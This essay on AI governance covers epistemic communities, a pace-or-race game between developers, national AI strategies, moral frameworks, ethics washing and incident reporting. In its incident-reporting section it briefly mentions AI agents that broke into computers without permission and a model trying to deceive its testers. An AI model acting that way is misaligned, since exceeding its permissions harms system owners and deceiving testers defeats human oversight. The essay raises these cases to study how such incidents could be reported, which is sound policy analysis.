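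Haas thought his argument had limits, because the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow experts' advice. In the same issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the economic order that followed the Second World War, and found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. Advanced AI was such an area ten years ago, but presidents now argue about it.

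*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticizes most of the research that followed for looking narrowly at groups of scientists, in single case studies. From one case it is hard to tell whether experts persuaded a government or whether the government had already made up its mind and picked experts who agreed with it. Haas's contributors used a better method, comparing policymakers' beliefs at different times and comparing countries with an active expert community to countries without one.

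### The legal category

Once lawmakers agree on a problem, someone has to define what the rule covers. The wording determines which office enforces the rule, what evidence it needs and who can complain to it.

The makers of a companionship app for lonely teenagers would face very different duties for the same software, depending on how lawmakers and judges classify it. If lawmakers class it as a toy, product inspectors will ask whether it is safe for children. If they class it as a medical treatment, the company will have to produce clinical evidence. If American judges treat its output as protected speech, many restrictions will be hard to defend in court.

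Boine argues that the EU's AI Act contains categories from two groups of people who disagreed about what AI is. One group thought of it as software that makes decisions about individuals, and the other as a general capability that grows with computation. She does not think the two ideas are incompatible, but each group wrote a category to fit its own examples. Officials who apply the Act have to use those definitions even if everyone has stopped believing the story behind them. A legal category can therefore prolong a story's influence, which is good if the story was right and a problem if it was wrong.

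The choice of category can also move authority from one agency to another. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Western governments hand AI to scattered specialist regulators, who put review ahead of expansion, because they treat it as a safety issue rather than a matter of mobilising resources. China, by contrast, set up a National Data Administration in 2023. The commentary presents the Western arrangement as a handicap, but people who want careful review might welcome it. The framing also explains less than the commentary suggests. Australia had already divided responsibility for data among several agencies, so calling AI a safety issue determined, at most, which of them got the work.

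### Predicting one another

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said that no company or country can easily slow down alone. Whether a shared story can help depends on how much a developer gains by racing while its rival holds back. A small game makes this precise. The numbers in it are only illustrative.

Two developers each decide whether to pace or race, without seeing the other's decision. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same choices.

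| The developer's choice | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, where a lone lead is worth 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Race, where a lone lead is worth 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Race, where a lone lead is worth 5 and racing carries a penalty of 3 | 2 | −1 |

If a lone lead is worth 3 and a developer thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least 2/3. A developer who puts the probability at 80 per cent expects 3.2 from pacing and 2.8 from racing, and will pace. A developer who puts it at 50 per cent expects 2 from pacing and 2.5 from racing, and will race, even though both developers would be better off if both paced.

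Two developers can pace their work without an inspector if each confidently expects the other to do the same, because neither then gains by racing. But mutual racing is just as stable, so developers that distrust each other can get stuck racing. Even a developer that would happily pace will race if it thinks its rival doubts that it will pace, because a doubtful rival will race. A public letter can therefore do more than a series of private assurances, since everyone who reads it knows that the others have read it too.

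Even so, a promise is weak evidence. A developer that secretly plans to race gets 3 if its rival paces and 2 if its rival races, so it also wants the rival to pace and will make the same promise as an honest developer. The rival needs a way to check the promise. Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside each company would provide one if the evaluators could tell competitors what they found.

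Now suppose that a lone lead is worth 5. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is greater than 4*p* for every value of *p* from 0 to 1. Even a developer who is certain that its rival will pace does better by racing, because it gets 5 instead of 4. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and changing the developers' beliefs about each other's plans would not change their decision to race.

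A penalty of 3 for racing makes each developer pace, whatever it expects the other to do. With the penalty, a lone racer ends up with 2 and two racers with −1 each. If *p* is the probability that the other developer paces, racing is worth 3*p* − 1, which is always less than the 4*p* from pacing.

A penalty and a shared belief can also work together. With a lone lead worth 5, any penalty above 2 makes pacing the better choice regardless of trust, while a penalty between 1 and 2 does so only for developers who trust each other enough. If the penalty is 1.5, for example, a developer should pace if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. Unreliable enforcement lowers the expected penalty. If inspectors catch only half of those who race, a penalty of 3 has an expected value of 1.5, and developers who distrust each other will still race. If inspectors catch fewer than a third,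 the expected penalty falls below 1 and all developers will race.

So stories may be enough when developers already prefer joint restraint to a lone lead and only doubt that the others will hold back. When developers would rather have the lone lead, someone has to be able to detect racing and penalize it. Voluntary commitments can reduce the doubt, but they don't make a lone lead less attractive.

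Much of the disagreement between people who accept the loss-of-control narrative and people who accept the race narrative is about which of these situations AI companies and governments are in. A lone lead is worth 3 or less to someone who thinks the winner would lose control of its own system, and 5 or far more to someone who expects a decisive military advantage. Narratives can therefore also affect governance by changing how much a company values winning. A company that came to believe an uncontrollable AI was worthless even to its owner would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma, without anyone imposing a penalty. That is perhaps the best argument for taking narratives seriously, though it would take strong evidence of danger to persuade people who stand to make a great deal of money from winning.

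Real developers face a harder problem than these two. Suppose a developer has five rivals, thinks each independently has a 90 per cent chance of pacing, and gains from pacing only if all five do. The chance that all five will pace is about 59 per cent, which is below the two-thirds the developer needs even in the easier game. But real developers choose repeatedly, so a company can go back to racing if a rival cheats, provided it finds out in time.

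### Beliefs that make themselves true

A self-fulfilling belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. In the game where a lone lead is worth 3, two developers who each put the other's chance of pacing below two-thirds will both race, and each will see its suspicion confirmed. Neither will learn that the other would have paced if it had been more confident that its rival would too.

Boine sees the same pattern in foreign policy. Realists hold that states exist in anarchy and have to pursue power. A government that believes this will make threats, and the threats will produce the hostility that realists predict. Leaders who believe in cooperation may set up institutions that make cooperation possible. Her example is the European Union, whose members accept that its authority overrides their own in many areas because they believe in common rules.

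Boine extends the idea to technology. She writes that most of the people who first joined OpenAI sincerely believed in its mission of building artificial general intelligence, and that this conviction led them to results most others had thought impossible. She rightly leaves open whether they can reach the goal itself. A belief can become true because people hold it when the outcome depends on what people do, as with trust, investment or war, but a model does not become safe because many people believe it is.

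The best-known application to AI concerns the race narrative. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the risks of both race rhetoric and an actual race. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. An article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that countries that believe they are in a race will rush AI systems into use before they are safe, and that this threatens each country more than falling behind would. In the game, talk of a race lowers each side's estimate of the probability that the other will pace, and if that estimate falls below two-thirds, the talk has helped to create the race.

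This warning has less force if a lone lead is worth 5, because then the developers will race whatever anyone says. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. People who talked about a race were partly describing competition that already existed and would have continued under another name.

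Showing that rhetoric did harm would require a case in which someone raced harder than the rivalry warranted. Boine thinks the United States did this when its officials interpreted a Chinese plan that never mentioned their country as evidence of a new Cold War. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI, which might encourage collaboration. If they are right about the effect of words, changing the description is an easy precaution, although a government that fears its rival has little reason to use friendlier language first.

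### Whose authority people accept

Governments can enforce a rule more easily when most people think it deserves to be obeyed. Officials who write national AI strategies seem aware of this. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, interviewed policy advisers who had worked on several of these strategies. One said that the drafters kept the goals general because the strategy was meant to create "a political mandate for action". Ministers could then point to an agreed vision when they asked for money or proposed a regulation. The advisers also wanted to reach the public and mentioned videos and media briefings. One hoped to calm the "hysteria" in the press.

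A mandate also binds the government that claims it. Bareis and Katzenbach draw on the sociologists Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who observed that a technical option can become a promise and then a requirement. A prime minister who announces that the country will lead in AI gives companies and voters a reason to complain if it doesn't. Once officials have set up institutes and paid for computers, changing course becomes expensive and embarrassing. This kind of legitimacy helps whichever programme a government has announced, even if the programme is reckless.

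Finnemore and Sikkink's three-stage life cycle of norms explains how such expectations can spread between countries. First, committed people, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade a few states to accept a new standard of proper behaviour. Once enough states have accepted it, others follow in a cascade, partly because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society. Finally, people take the standard for granted and stop arguing about it.

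The spread of national AI strategies looks like a small norm cascade. Canada published its strategy in 2017, and by February 2020 at least 21 European countries had published their own. But a state can publish a strategy for its reputation and then do very little. The norm that a serious country leads in AI can also spread this way as easily as the more cautious norm that a serious country tests AI before using it.

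Boine proposes a story she thinks would be self-fulfilling and beneficial. Governments would present regulation as the infrastructure that lets people trust AI, and firms would earn that trust by obeying the rules and treating customers fairly. Customers who felt safe would buy more, and honest firms would profit. Her plan relies on customers recognizing which firms deserve their trust. If they can't, a careless firm can tell the same story and get the same benefit, much like the developer in the game who promises to pace.

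### What national strategies reveal

Researchers who study shared narratives often examine national AI strategies, which governments published at about the same time. Bareis and Katzenbach closely read fourteen documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, almost all from 2017 to 2020. They grouped the recurring themes and then looked at how the documents combined them into an argument.

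All four countries made much the same argument. They described AI as a historic change that nobody can stop and warned that a country that falls behind will lose wealth and security. They also said that national leaders must step in because the future is uncertain. Bareis and Katzenbach noticed that these claims do not fit together well, since leaders would have little to decide if the course of AI were already fixed.

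But the four governments wanted different things from AI. German officials linked it to manufacturing and to the freedoms in their constitution. French officials wrote about medicine, clean transport and human progress. The first Trump administration wanted to remove barriers for American industry, and the Chinese government hoped to monitor public security and maintain social stability.

This result weakens the claim that the common narrative drives policy, because a story that all four governments tell can't explain why they want different things. It might explain why each of them felt that it needed a national programme at all. The differing imaginaries are a more promising explanation for the content of the programmes, but Bareis and Katzenbach trace them to differences in culture, politics and economics, and those differences could have produced the policies on their own.

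Ulnicane and colleagues analysed a wider set of 49 documents, published between 2016 and 2018 by governments, international organisations, consultancies, think tanks and civil society groups in the European Union and the United States. Six researchers coded passages about the roles of the state and society. In the frame they found, the problem is that a few large companies dominate AI, and the remedy is for the state and the public to take a more active part. The state was expected both to promote AI and to protect people from it, which the researchers read as an attempt to appeal to both sides of the controversy. The documents hardly ever defined "governance", and they said little about how to stop powerful interests from capturing public consultations. So many organisations may have accepted the frame because it left these difficult questions unanswered.

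To study how AI strategies appeal to emotion, Bucher and colleagues read 22 strategies from 21 European countries, totalling 1,068 pages, and one of them spent six months as a participant on three committees drafting strategies. In the strategies, they found values such as fairness attributed to "good" AI, the fear of falling behind set next to the hope of a better life, and AI connected to national identity. The Czech strategy, for instance, includes a reminder that a Czech writer coined the word "robot". Using software that rates sentences as positive or negative, they found warnings throughout the Belgian strategy, mostly near the beginning of Iceland's, and later in Germany's. They say that they did not trace effects on anyone's behaviour or measure what readers felt.

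Similar wording can arise for several reasons other than persuasion. Officials copy each other, and Ulnicane and colleagues found that some authors openly said they had reviewed other countries' policies. Officials also follow instructions. In December 2018 the European Commission presented a plan for every member state to have a strategy by mid-2019, so a burst of similar documents was to be expected. Governments may also use standard narratives to avoid blame, as Guenduez and Mettler suggest. Bucher and colleagues cite this research and say that what they saw on the drafting committees is consistent with it.

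Sometimes a policy decision may shape the narrative rather than result from it. An adviser told Bucher and colleagues that in one country the president had "imposed the rhetoric". If the president had already decided to promote AI, the narrative served to justify that decision.

Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues make a stronger causal claim in *How national narratives drive AI policy* (2026). They compared the United States, China and the European Union in pairs, and argue that different national narratives produce conflicting AI policies, which then get in the way of international cooperation. Bareis and Katzenbach found similar narratives, but they use the word differently. Yang and colleagues mean stories, rooted in a country's history, about who its people are and what its government should do about technology, which is close to what Bareis and Katzenbach call an imaginary.

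Yang and colleagues say that economic interests and technical disagreements do not fully explain the differences in policy. They may be right, but the three powers also differ in wealth, political system and dependence on foreign chips, and a comparison of three cases can't separate the effects of those differences from the effects of narratives. Their practical advice doesn't depend on which explanation is correct. They would like policymakers to understand one another's narratives, but as a more realistic option they recommend looking for narrow technical areas where all sides need the same thing. If that works, countries can coordinate at least some rules without much shared understanding.

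The choice of document can also change the result. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* placed the United States among the countries most concerned with growth, based on its 2025 Action Plan. The paper notes that the legislative recommendations of March 2026, also an official American text, would have placed the country elsewhere. A researcher who treats one document as a nation's narrative may be describing only the views of the office that wrote it.

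Haas's method of comparison would give better evidence than another count of shared phrases. Researchers could compare countries with similar interests but different narratives to see whether their later budgets and laws differ. Two small, rich Nordic countries would make a fairer test than the United States and China. Researchers could also check early drafts to see whether a story appeared before the decision it supposedly caused, and whether anyone dropped a preferred option because of it.

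## The case for a common moral framework, and for agreement without one

Two governments could agree on every fact about an AI system and still make opposite decisions about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, both accept that delaying the system for ten years would lead to 100 million deaths, because new medicines would arrive later, but would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that reduction would prevent 80 million deaths on average. The first government goes ahead because it expects the delay to cause more deaths than it prevents. The second waits because it holds that nobody may risk everyone's survival for a larger expected gain. More research would not settle their disagreement, because neither has made a factual mistake.

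People need a moral framework to answer the questions that such estimates leave open. Are some losses unacceptable whatever the gain? Do foreigners and people not yet born count as much as a government's own citizens? May one government take a risk on behalf of billions of people who never elected it?

Advocates of a common framework argue that countries cannot safely answer these questions separately. If ten countries can build a dangerous system and nine decide to wait, the tenth country's choice determines whether all of them face the danger. Countries that agree on what they must not risk can at least try to write that agreement into a treaty. But the main candidates for a common framework start from different premises, and each would lead to different advice on at least one major decision.

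### Rights, religion, future people and care

Human rights are the common moral framework that governments have supported most. Experts from 102 member states negotiated UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics, with the United States and the Holy See attending as observers (UNESCO, *Final Report of the Rapporteur*, 2021). All 193 member states then adopted it (AlgorithmWatch, *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*, 2021). The preamble bases norms for AI on international and national law and on human rights (UNESCO, 2022), so a government that accepts the Recommendation is mostly applying promises it has already made.

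Someone who thinks in terms of rights starts from what nobody may do to a person, even for a good result. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes the most specific passage of UNESCO's Recommendation, which rejects using AI for social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and mass surveillance. UNESCO also wants ultimate responsibility always to rest with a human, and opposes giving AI systems legal personality. A government that fears terrorists will use an advanced model to design a virus might want to monitor everyone's conversations with AI. An official who counted only expected deaths might agree to this if the danger were great enough. Under the Recommendation, the government should look for narrower means, such as warrants or controls on laboratory supplies.

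Catholic teaching also relies on dignity but gives a different reason for it. In the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), two church departments ask whether each use of AI promotes human dignity, the vocation of the human person and the common good. The Vatican treats intelligence as a gift and part of how God created people in his image. Pope Leo XIV developed this teaching in May 2026 in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical. According to *Leo's First Encyclical*, an article on the Catholic website Where Peter Is, he holds that a person's dignity comes from God and does not depend on what the person can do. On this view, an AI that outperformed people at everything would not reduce their dignity.

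Pope Leo's advice is most distinctive on jobs. If a company replaced 10,000 clerks with AI but gave them notice and generous compensation, many human rights lawyers would probably be satisfied as long as it did not discriminate. But Semafor's *Pope calls for ‘disarming’ of AI in first encyclical* (2026) quotes Leo as writing that greater profits "cannot justify choices that systematically sacrifice jobs". He sees work as more than a source of income, so he would not consider compensation enough. Like many secular critics of AI, he also condemns autonomous weapons and calls for independent audits and ways for people to appeal against automated decisions.

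Philosophers who stress duties to future generations would also count future people when weighing the ten-year delay. If 100 billion people will live in the future provided that humanity survives, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point saves another billion lives in expectation, and waiting becomes much better than going ahead. Derek Parfit made the underlying argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he claimed that the difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everybody is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. Others reply that a person who never exists has not lost anything, so only the 80 million count. The calculation also depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, which nobody can reliably estimate.

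Duties to future generations can also be a reason to leave moral questions open. Some philosophers worry about value lock-in, in which one generation uses technology to keep its values in force indefinitely. Anyone who shares this worry has reason to oppose a permanent moral framework for AI, even one they agree with.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, applies the political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care to AI in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In Tronto's ethics, a good decision begins with noticing what particular people need. Tang objects that a few researchers and executives currently decide, for billions of users, what counts as good behaviour by an AI system. If a developer wanted to sell one model to grade exams and advise judges in fifty countries, Tang would first ask who wrote its rules, while others might ask whether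 those rules respect rights or protect future people. Tang would also want each community to have continuing power to correct the rules.

Tang's main evidence comes from Taiwan, where AI-generated advertisements impersonated celebrities to defraud people. The government sent 200,000 text messages to randomly chosen citizens, asking what to do. A group of 447 people, chosen to mirror the population, then deliberated in groups of ten. They looked for proposals that people with different views could find reasonable, and within months parliament unanimously supported new laws. Tang says the scam advertisements were gone by 2025. The example is encouraging, but it comes from someone who helped run the programme. It also concerns fraud, which almost everyone opposes, and citizens would have found it harder to agree on whether to delay a medical breakthrough.

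### How much the guidelines agree

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted the principles in 84 AI ethics documents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and justice or fairness in 68, followed by avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. No principle appeared in all 84. The United States and the United Kingdom together had produced more than a third of the documents, so the overlap was partly agreement among organisations in two countries. Corrêa and colleagues did a similar count of 200 documents in *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), and transparency was again the most common principle, appearing in about four-fifths of them.

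These counts show that organisations share a vocabulary, but Jobin and her colleagues also found that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered and whom they bound. Wa Nkongolo's *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar pattern among governments. It briefly compares six jurisdictions that broadly share words such as fairness and accountability but regulate very differently. The European Union, for example, sorts systems by their risk to fundamental rights, while China has separate rules for particular technologies and gives social stability priority over individual autonomy.

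Suppose a court uses software to mark defendants as likely to commit another crime. There are two groups of 1,000 defendants. In the first, 500 will reoffend, and in the second, 200 will. The software marks 500 people in the first group, of whom 400 reoffend, and 200 people in the second, of whom 160 reoffend. A mark is correct 80 per cent of the time in both groups, so the company that makes the software calls it fair.

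A defence lawyer looks at the people who would not have reoffended. The software wrongly marks 100 of the 500 such people in the first group, or 20 per cent, and 40 of the 800 in the second, or 5 per cent. The lawyer calls the software unfair because these defendants are four times as likely to be marked if they are in the first group. If the company raised the second group's rate of wrongful marks to 20 per cent, without catching any more of the people who will reoffend, only half the marks in that group would be correct.

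Better engineering cannot fully resolve disagreements about what fairness requires. When two groups reoffend at different rates, software that sometimes flags people who would not reoffend cannot make its flags equally accurate for both groups and also give both the same false positive and false negative rates. The news organisation ProPublica and the company Northpointe had largely this disagreement in 2016 about COMPAS, a program used in American courts. Both favoured fairness, so a judge could not have used a guideline recommending fairness to decide which of them was right.

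UNESCO's passage on surveillance is more specific but leaves a similar gap. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* noted that UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the guidelines did not name any country or company that practised social scoring or mass surveillance. A government could therefore vote for the ban believing it applied to others. Shared wording can still be useful to outsiders. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, welcomed the passages on surveillance and on the rights of affected people, and pointed out that the European Commission's draft AI Act lacked such language.

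### Agreeing on the rule and not on the reasons

Shared principles don't guarantee agreement about cases, and they may not be necessary for agreement on rules. The philosopher Jacques Maritain told a well-known story about the work on human rights in the 1940s, when someone was astonished that supporters of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

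John Rawls developed a theory of such agreement in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He asked how a society could be both just and stable when its citizens hold religious and philosophical doctrines that cannot all be true. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which citizens accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons found in their own doctrine. A Catholic may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, while an atheist may support it because people should run their own lives.

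In an overlapping consensus, people have moral reasons for the principles they share and keep to them even when the balance of power shifts. Rawls distinguished this from a truce. Catholics and Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe tolerated each other in places where neither side could win, and either might have stopped doing so if it had become stronger.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought that people often find it easier to agree on something more concrete than a theory. In an incompletely theorized agreement, they accept a particular result, and perhaps a narrow reason for it, but leave the deeper theory unsettled. Two judges can agree that an employer must pay an injured worker even if one wants to deter carelessness and the other wants to correct an injustice. Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires.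 Most AI ethics guidelines seem to be agreements of this second kind.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreement to researchers who worry about present problems such as algorithmic bias and those who worry about much more advanced AI. They recommend such an agreement when the underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem needs urgent attention. They suggest four areas where both camps might support the same policies: caution in publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection against AI-made disinformation, and restrictions on systems that covertly steer people's behaviour. One person might support the last of these because companies manipulate customers today, and another because a future government could use such systems to make its values permanent.

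They also argue that a united group has more influence, because politicians treat quarrelling experts as just another set of lobbyists. They compare the nanotechnology researchers of the early 2000s, whose public feud may have weakened their influence, with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. Three or four historical cases cannot show that unity made the difference, since the united experts may have had an easier problem. The two camps in AI also stayed divided, for example over the 2023 pause letter. But the EU's AI Act contains rules that each camp wanted, so legislators can sometimes combine the aims of both camps even when the researchers won't work together.

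### An example: reporting incidents

Suppose a legislature proposes that AI developers must tell a public authority within three days if one of their systems seriously injures someone or breaks into a computer without permission. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the break-ins by its agents in July 2026.

A person who fears losing control of AI would support the rule because small escapes may warn of a large one. A critic of corporate power would support it because injured people can rarely find out what happened inside a company. An official concerned mainly with rivalry with China would want to know quickly whether a break-in was an accident or a foreign attack. An engineer who sees AI as a normal technology would point to aviation, where investigators have made flying safer by studying accidents. Some of these people have incompatible beliefs about where AI is heading, but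 the legislature can pass the rule without deciding who is right.

The agreement starts to break down when someone has to define an incident. A model that tries to deceive its testers in a sealed laboratory has hurt nobody, but the person who fears a loss of control would want that reported more than anything else. The critic of corporate power would want reports of wrongly refused welfare benefits, even if each refusal looked minor. They may also disagree about who should be able to read the reports. Victims need them to be public, while the security official wants to keep them secret because they may explain how to carry out an attack.

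They would also disagree about blame. In the United States, pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a confidential safety system can usually avoid a penalty, because regulators want to learn about as many mistakes as possible. The engineer would probably copy this arrangement, but the critic would see it as a way for rich companies to confess and escape liability.

Legislators can settle some of these questions by compromise. They could publish a summary and keep the technical details secret, or protect individual employees who report mistakes but hold the company liable. If they leave "serious incident" undefined to win everyone's vote, they only postpone the dispute until an official has to apply the term. Stix and Maas recognise this danger, warning that a careless agreement may settle on a phrase like "responsible AI development", which would give no one a duty and would discourage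 people from discussing their differences. Critics who accuse companies of ethics washing make a similar complaint. Stix and Maas propose tying each agreement to a definite policy, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

Even a precise agreement may not last. Suppose an AI company supports the reporting rule only because it fears a stricter law. If a new government drops the stricter law, the company no longer has a reason to support reporting. Its position resembles the truce Rawls described. Stix and Maas add that the parties to an agreement may not see where it will fail, because they haven't discussed their reasons for it. Agreeing can also end their discussion just before they would have found a better policy. Stix and Maas regard such agreements as stopgaps, and acknowledge that their case for them assumes AI policy is urgent, which others may dispute.

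Agreement without a common framework has a more serious limit when it comes to the largest decisions. People can support incident reporting without agreeing on whether anyone should build superintelligence, but any rule on whether to build it must answer that question. Courts can also correct a poor compromise in a later case, but if the first uncontrolled superintelligence were a permanent disaster, no one could correct the mistake. Advocates of a common moral framework are therefore more convincing about rare, irreversible decisions than about the ordinary rules that make up most of AI governance.

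### Whose values?

The objection that a universal moral framework imposes one culture's values is older than AI. In 1947 the American Anthropological Association asked how a declaration of human rights could apply to all human beings without expressing only the values of Western Europe and America. AI gives it new force because a developer can build values into a product that people use everywhere. Tang cites research that compared GPT's answers to questions about values with those of people in many countries. The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers matched those of its people.

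Tang also points to the 2010s, when social media companies wrote global rules at headquarters and Facebook failed to stop military-run disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar. Tang prefers the method of Community Notes on X, where volunteers write corrections and a note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. The participants don't need to share a moral theory. But this method cannot protect a minority that both sides dislike, which is one reason to uphold human rights regardless of what citizens decide.

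Governments can misuse the objection too. A ruler who jails dissidents may say free speech is a foreign value, even though the dissidents belong to the same culture. Tang's approach partly avoids this problem because it consults citizens instead of letting a government speak for all of them.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, propose polycentric governance, in which many legitimate bodies oversee AI and none controls its morality. They want AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but recognize that this could easily become paternalism. To prevent that, they would require consent, so a user may ask a system to help with long-term goals, for example by discouraging late-night gambling, but a company may not decide on its own to improve the user. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, the kind of companies whose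 power the proposal would reduce. Catholic teaching has a similar idea, subsidiarity, which the Vatican applies when it asks for responses to AI at every level of society.

Polycentric governance answers the objection well when an AI system's effects stay within the community that chose its rules. It works less well for a system that could help someone make a virus, because the people at risk live under many different authorities. Laukkonen and colleagues include a common minimum in their own definition, which requires every system to remain "safe and cooperative" whatever else its users want from it. They also note that preventing harm is easier to defend across different value systems than promoting a particular idea of the good life.

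A workable arrangement would let communities largely decide how AI teaches, advises and entertains them, and hold every developer to the same tests for dangers that cross borders. One country could have a devout chatbot and another an irreverent one, but both would have to make their developers contain any system that might attack computers abroad. Countries would still have to agree on which dangers the common tests should cover. A government that considers only people alive today might accept a level of extinction risk that one concerned with future generations would reject.

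## The case that framing displaces institutional safeguards

A company can endorse every principle in an ethics guideline without accepting any enforceable duty. Some critics suspect that this is why companies endorse such principles. They think a focus on words, principles and distant dangers is replacing institutional safeguards, an effect called displacement.

Framing could displace institutional safeguards in four ways. Pledges could satisfy the people who would otherwise demand a law (substitution). Attention to distant dangers could leave too little for present ones (diversion). Talk of an unstoppable technology could make rules seem pointless (inevitability). Words such as "superintelligence" could obscure the companies and people responsible for what a system does (misdescription). Critics often conflate these, but each needs its own evidence. All four are claims about what would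 have happened if people had talked differently, so showing that a pledge is vague or that people in an industry like a story isn't enough to establish them.

### Pledges instead of laws

Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, made the substitution argument in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018). He thought that governments and companies had turned to ethics because it was easier than law, and that ethics was now serving as industry self-regulation. When a scandal makes voters angry and legislators start to draft a bill, companies publish principles and appoint an ethics board. The anger then fades, and the legislators turn to other matters. Because "ethics" has no agreed content, each company can also choose principles that it already satisfies.

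Brent Mittelstadt explained in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) why such principles make a poor replacement for law. Medicine has similar principles, but doctors also owe duties to their patients, share a long professional tradition, know tested ways of turning principles into practice, and answer to courts and licensing boards. Mittelstadt found AI development weak on all four counts. For example, a surgeon can lose her licence for ignoring a patient's refusal, but AI engineers aren't licensed, so they don't face that penalty for ignoring their employer's principle of fairness.

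However, a weak principle displaces a stronger rule only if someone would otherwise have passed that rule. If pledges do take the place of laws, legislators should drop or soften bills after companies make pledges, and the clearest evidence would be legislators citing the pledges as their reason. Companies should also make most of their pledges when a law looks likely, and lose interest when the threat passes. Laws that adopt the content of earlier pledges would be evidence against displacement.

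The European Union's work on AI rules offers evidence for both sides. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, wrote in 2019 that he had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They included lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. Members from industry objected to the phrase, and it disappeared from the published guidelines. Metzinger called the result ethics washing. But the AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring, so the softer guidelines did not prevent a law on that subject, though they may have delayed one. The Act excludes military systems, so it does not cover the weapons.

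Defenders of principles reply that principles can be a first step to law. Writing them gives officials a draft and shows who would support it. Public promises also make it embarrassing for a company to oppose the same measures in parliament. Wagner allowed for this by listing conditions under which ethical commitments would deserve respect, including independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a commitment conflicts with the law. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti accepted that companies use ethics as cover, but objected to critics who conclude that moral argument is worthless. A legislator who wants to ban social scoring, for example, has to make a moral argument against it.

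A pledge can apparently do either job. Which one it does probably depends on whether somebody has a bill ready when the pledge appears.

### Distant dangers and present ones

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan makes the strongest case that arguments about whether a future machine will kill everyone draw attention away from people whom AI already harms. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, gives examples such as Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their pace, and moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who watch footage of child abuse so that software can learn to filter it.

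He attributes part of this effect to money. Donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, pay for research on AI catastrophe, and young researchers follow the funding. He also argues that safety teams inside the companies provide "moral cover", because ordinary regulation looks trivial beside a paper on preventing extinction.

The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that the wrong people also come to count as experts. If people expect artificial general intelligence to transform medicine soon, the engineers who build it can seem better placed to plan a hospital than the nurses who work there. The institute cites as a warning the researchers who claimed in *Nature* that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon criticized them for missing systematic errors. Prospect's *We’re all going to die,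 but not from AI* made a related complaint in September 2026 about news coverage of Jacob Coxon, a junior researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It said that journalists mostly assumed the people who make the technology must know best.

The argument that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from present harms assumes that attention is scarce. If the argument is right, we would expect work on present harms to shrink, or grow more slowly, where talk of catastrophe grows, and legislators to give up protections against bias or surveillance in exchange for rules about future systems. If attention to both rose together, or legislators added the new rules while keeping the old ones, that would count against the argument.

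O'Sullivan's main legal example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. It covered civil rights and labour but put the firmest duties on developers of very large models. The order's contents don't show that workers would have got more if nobody had worried about large models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, putting American leadership in AI ahead of both kinds of protection. In the European Union, the AI Act kept its rules on discrimination when negotiators added duties for general-purpose models. Boine's complaint about companion chatbots is better evidence for O'Sullivan, because a focus on computation seems to have left a present harm outside the strictest rules.

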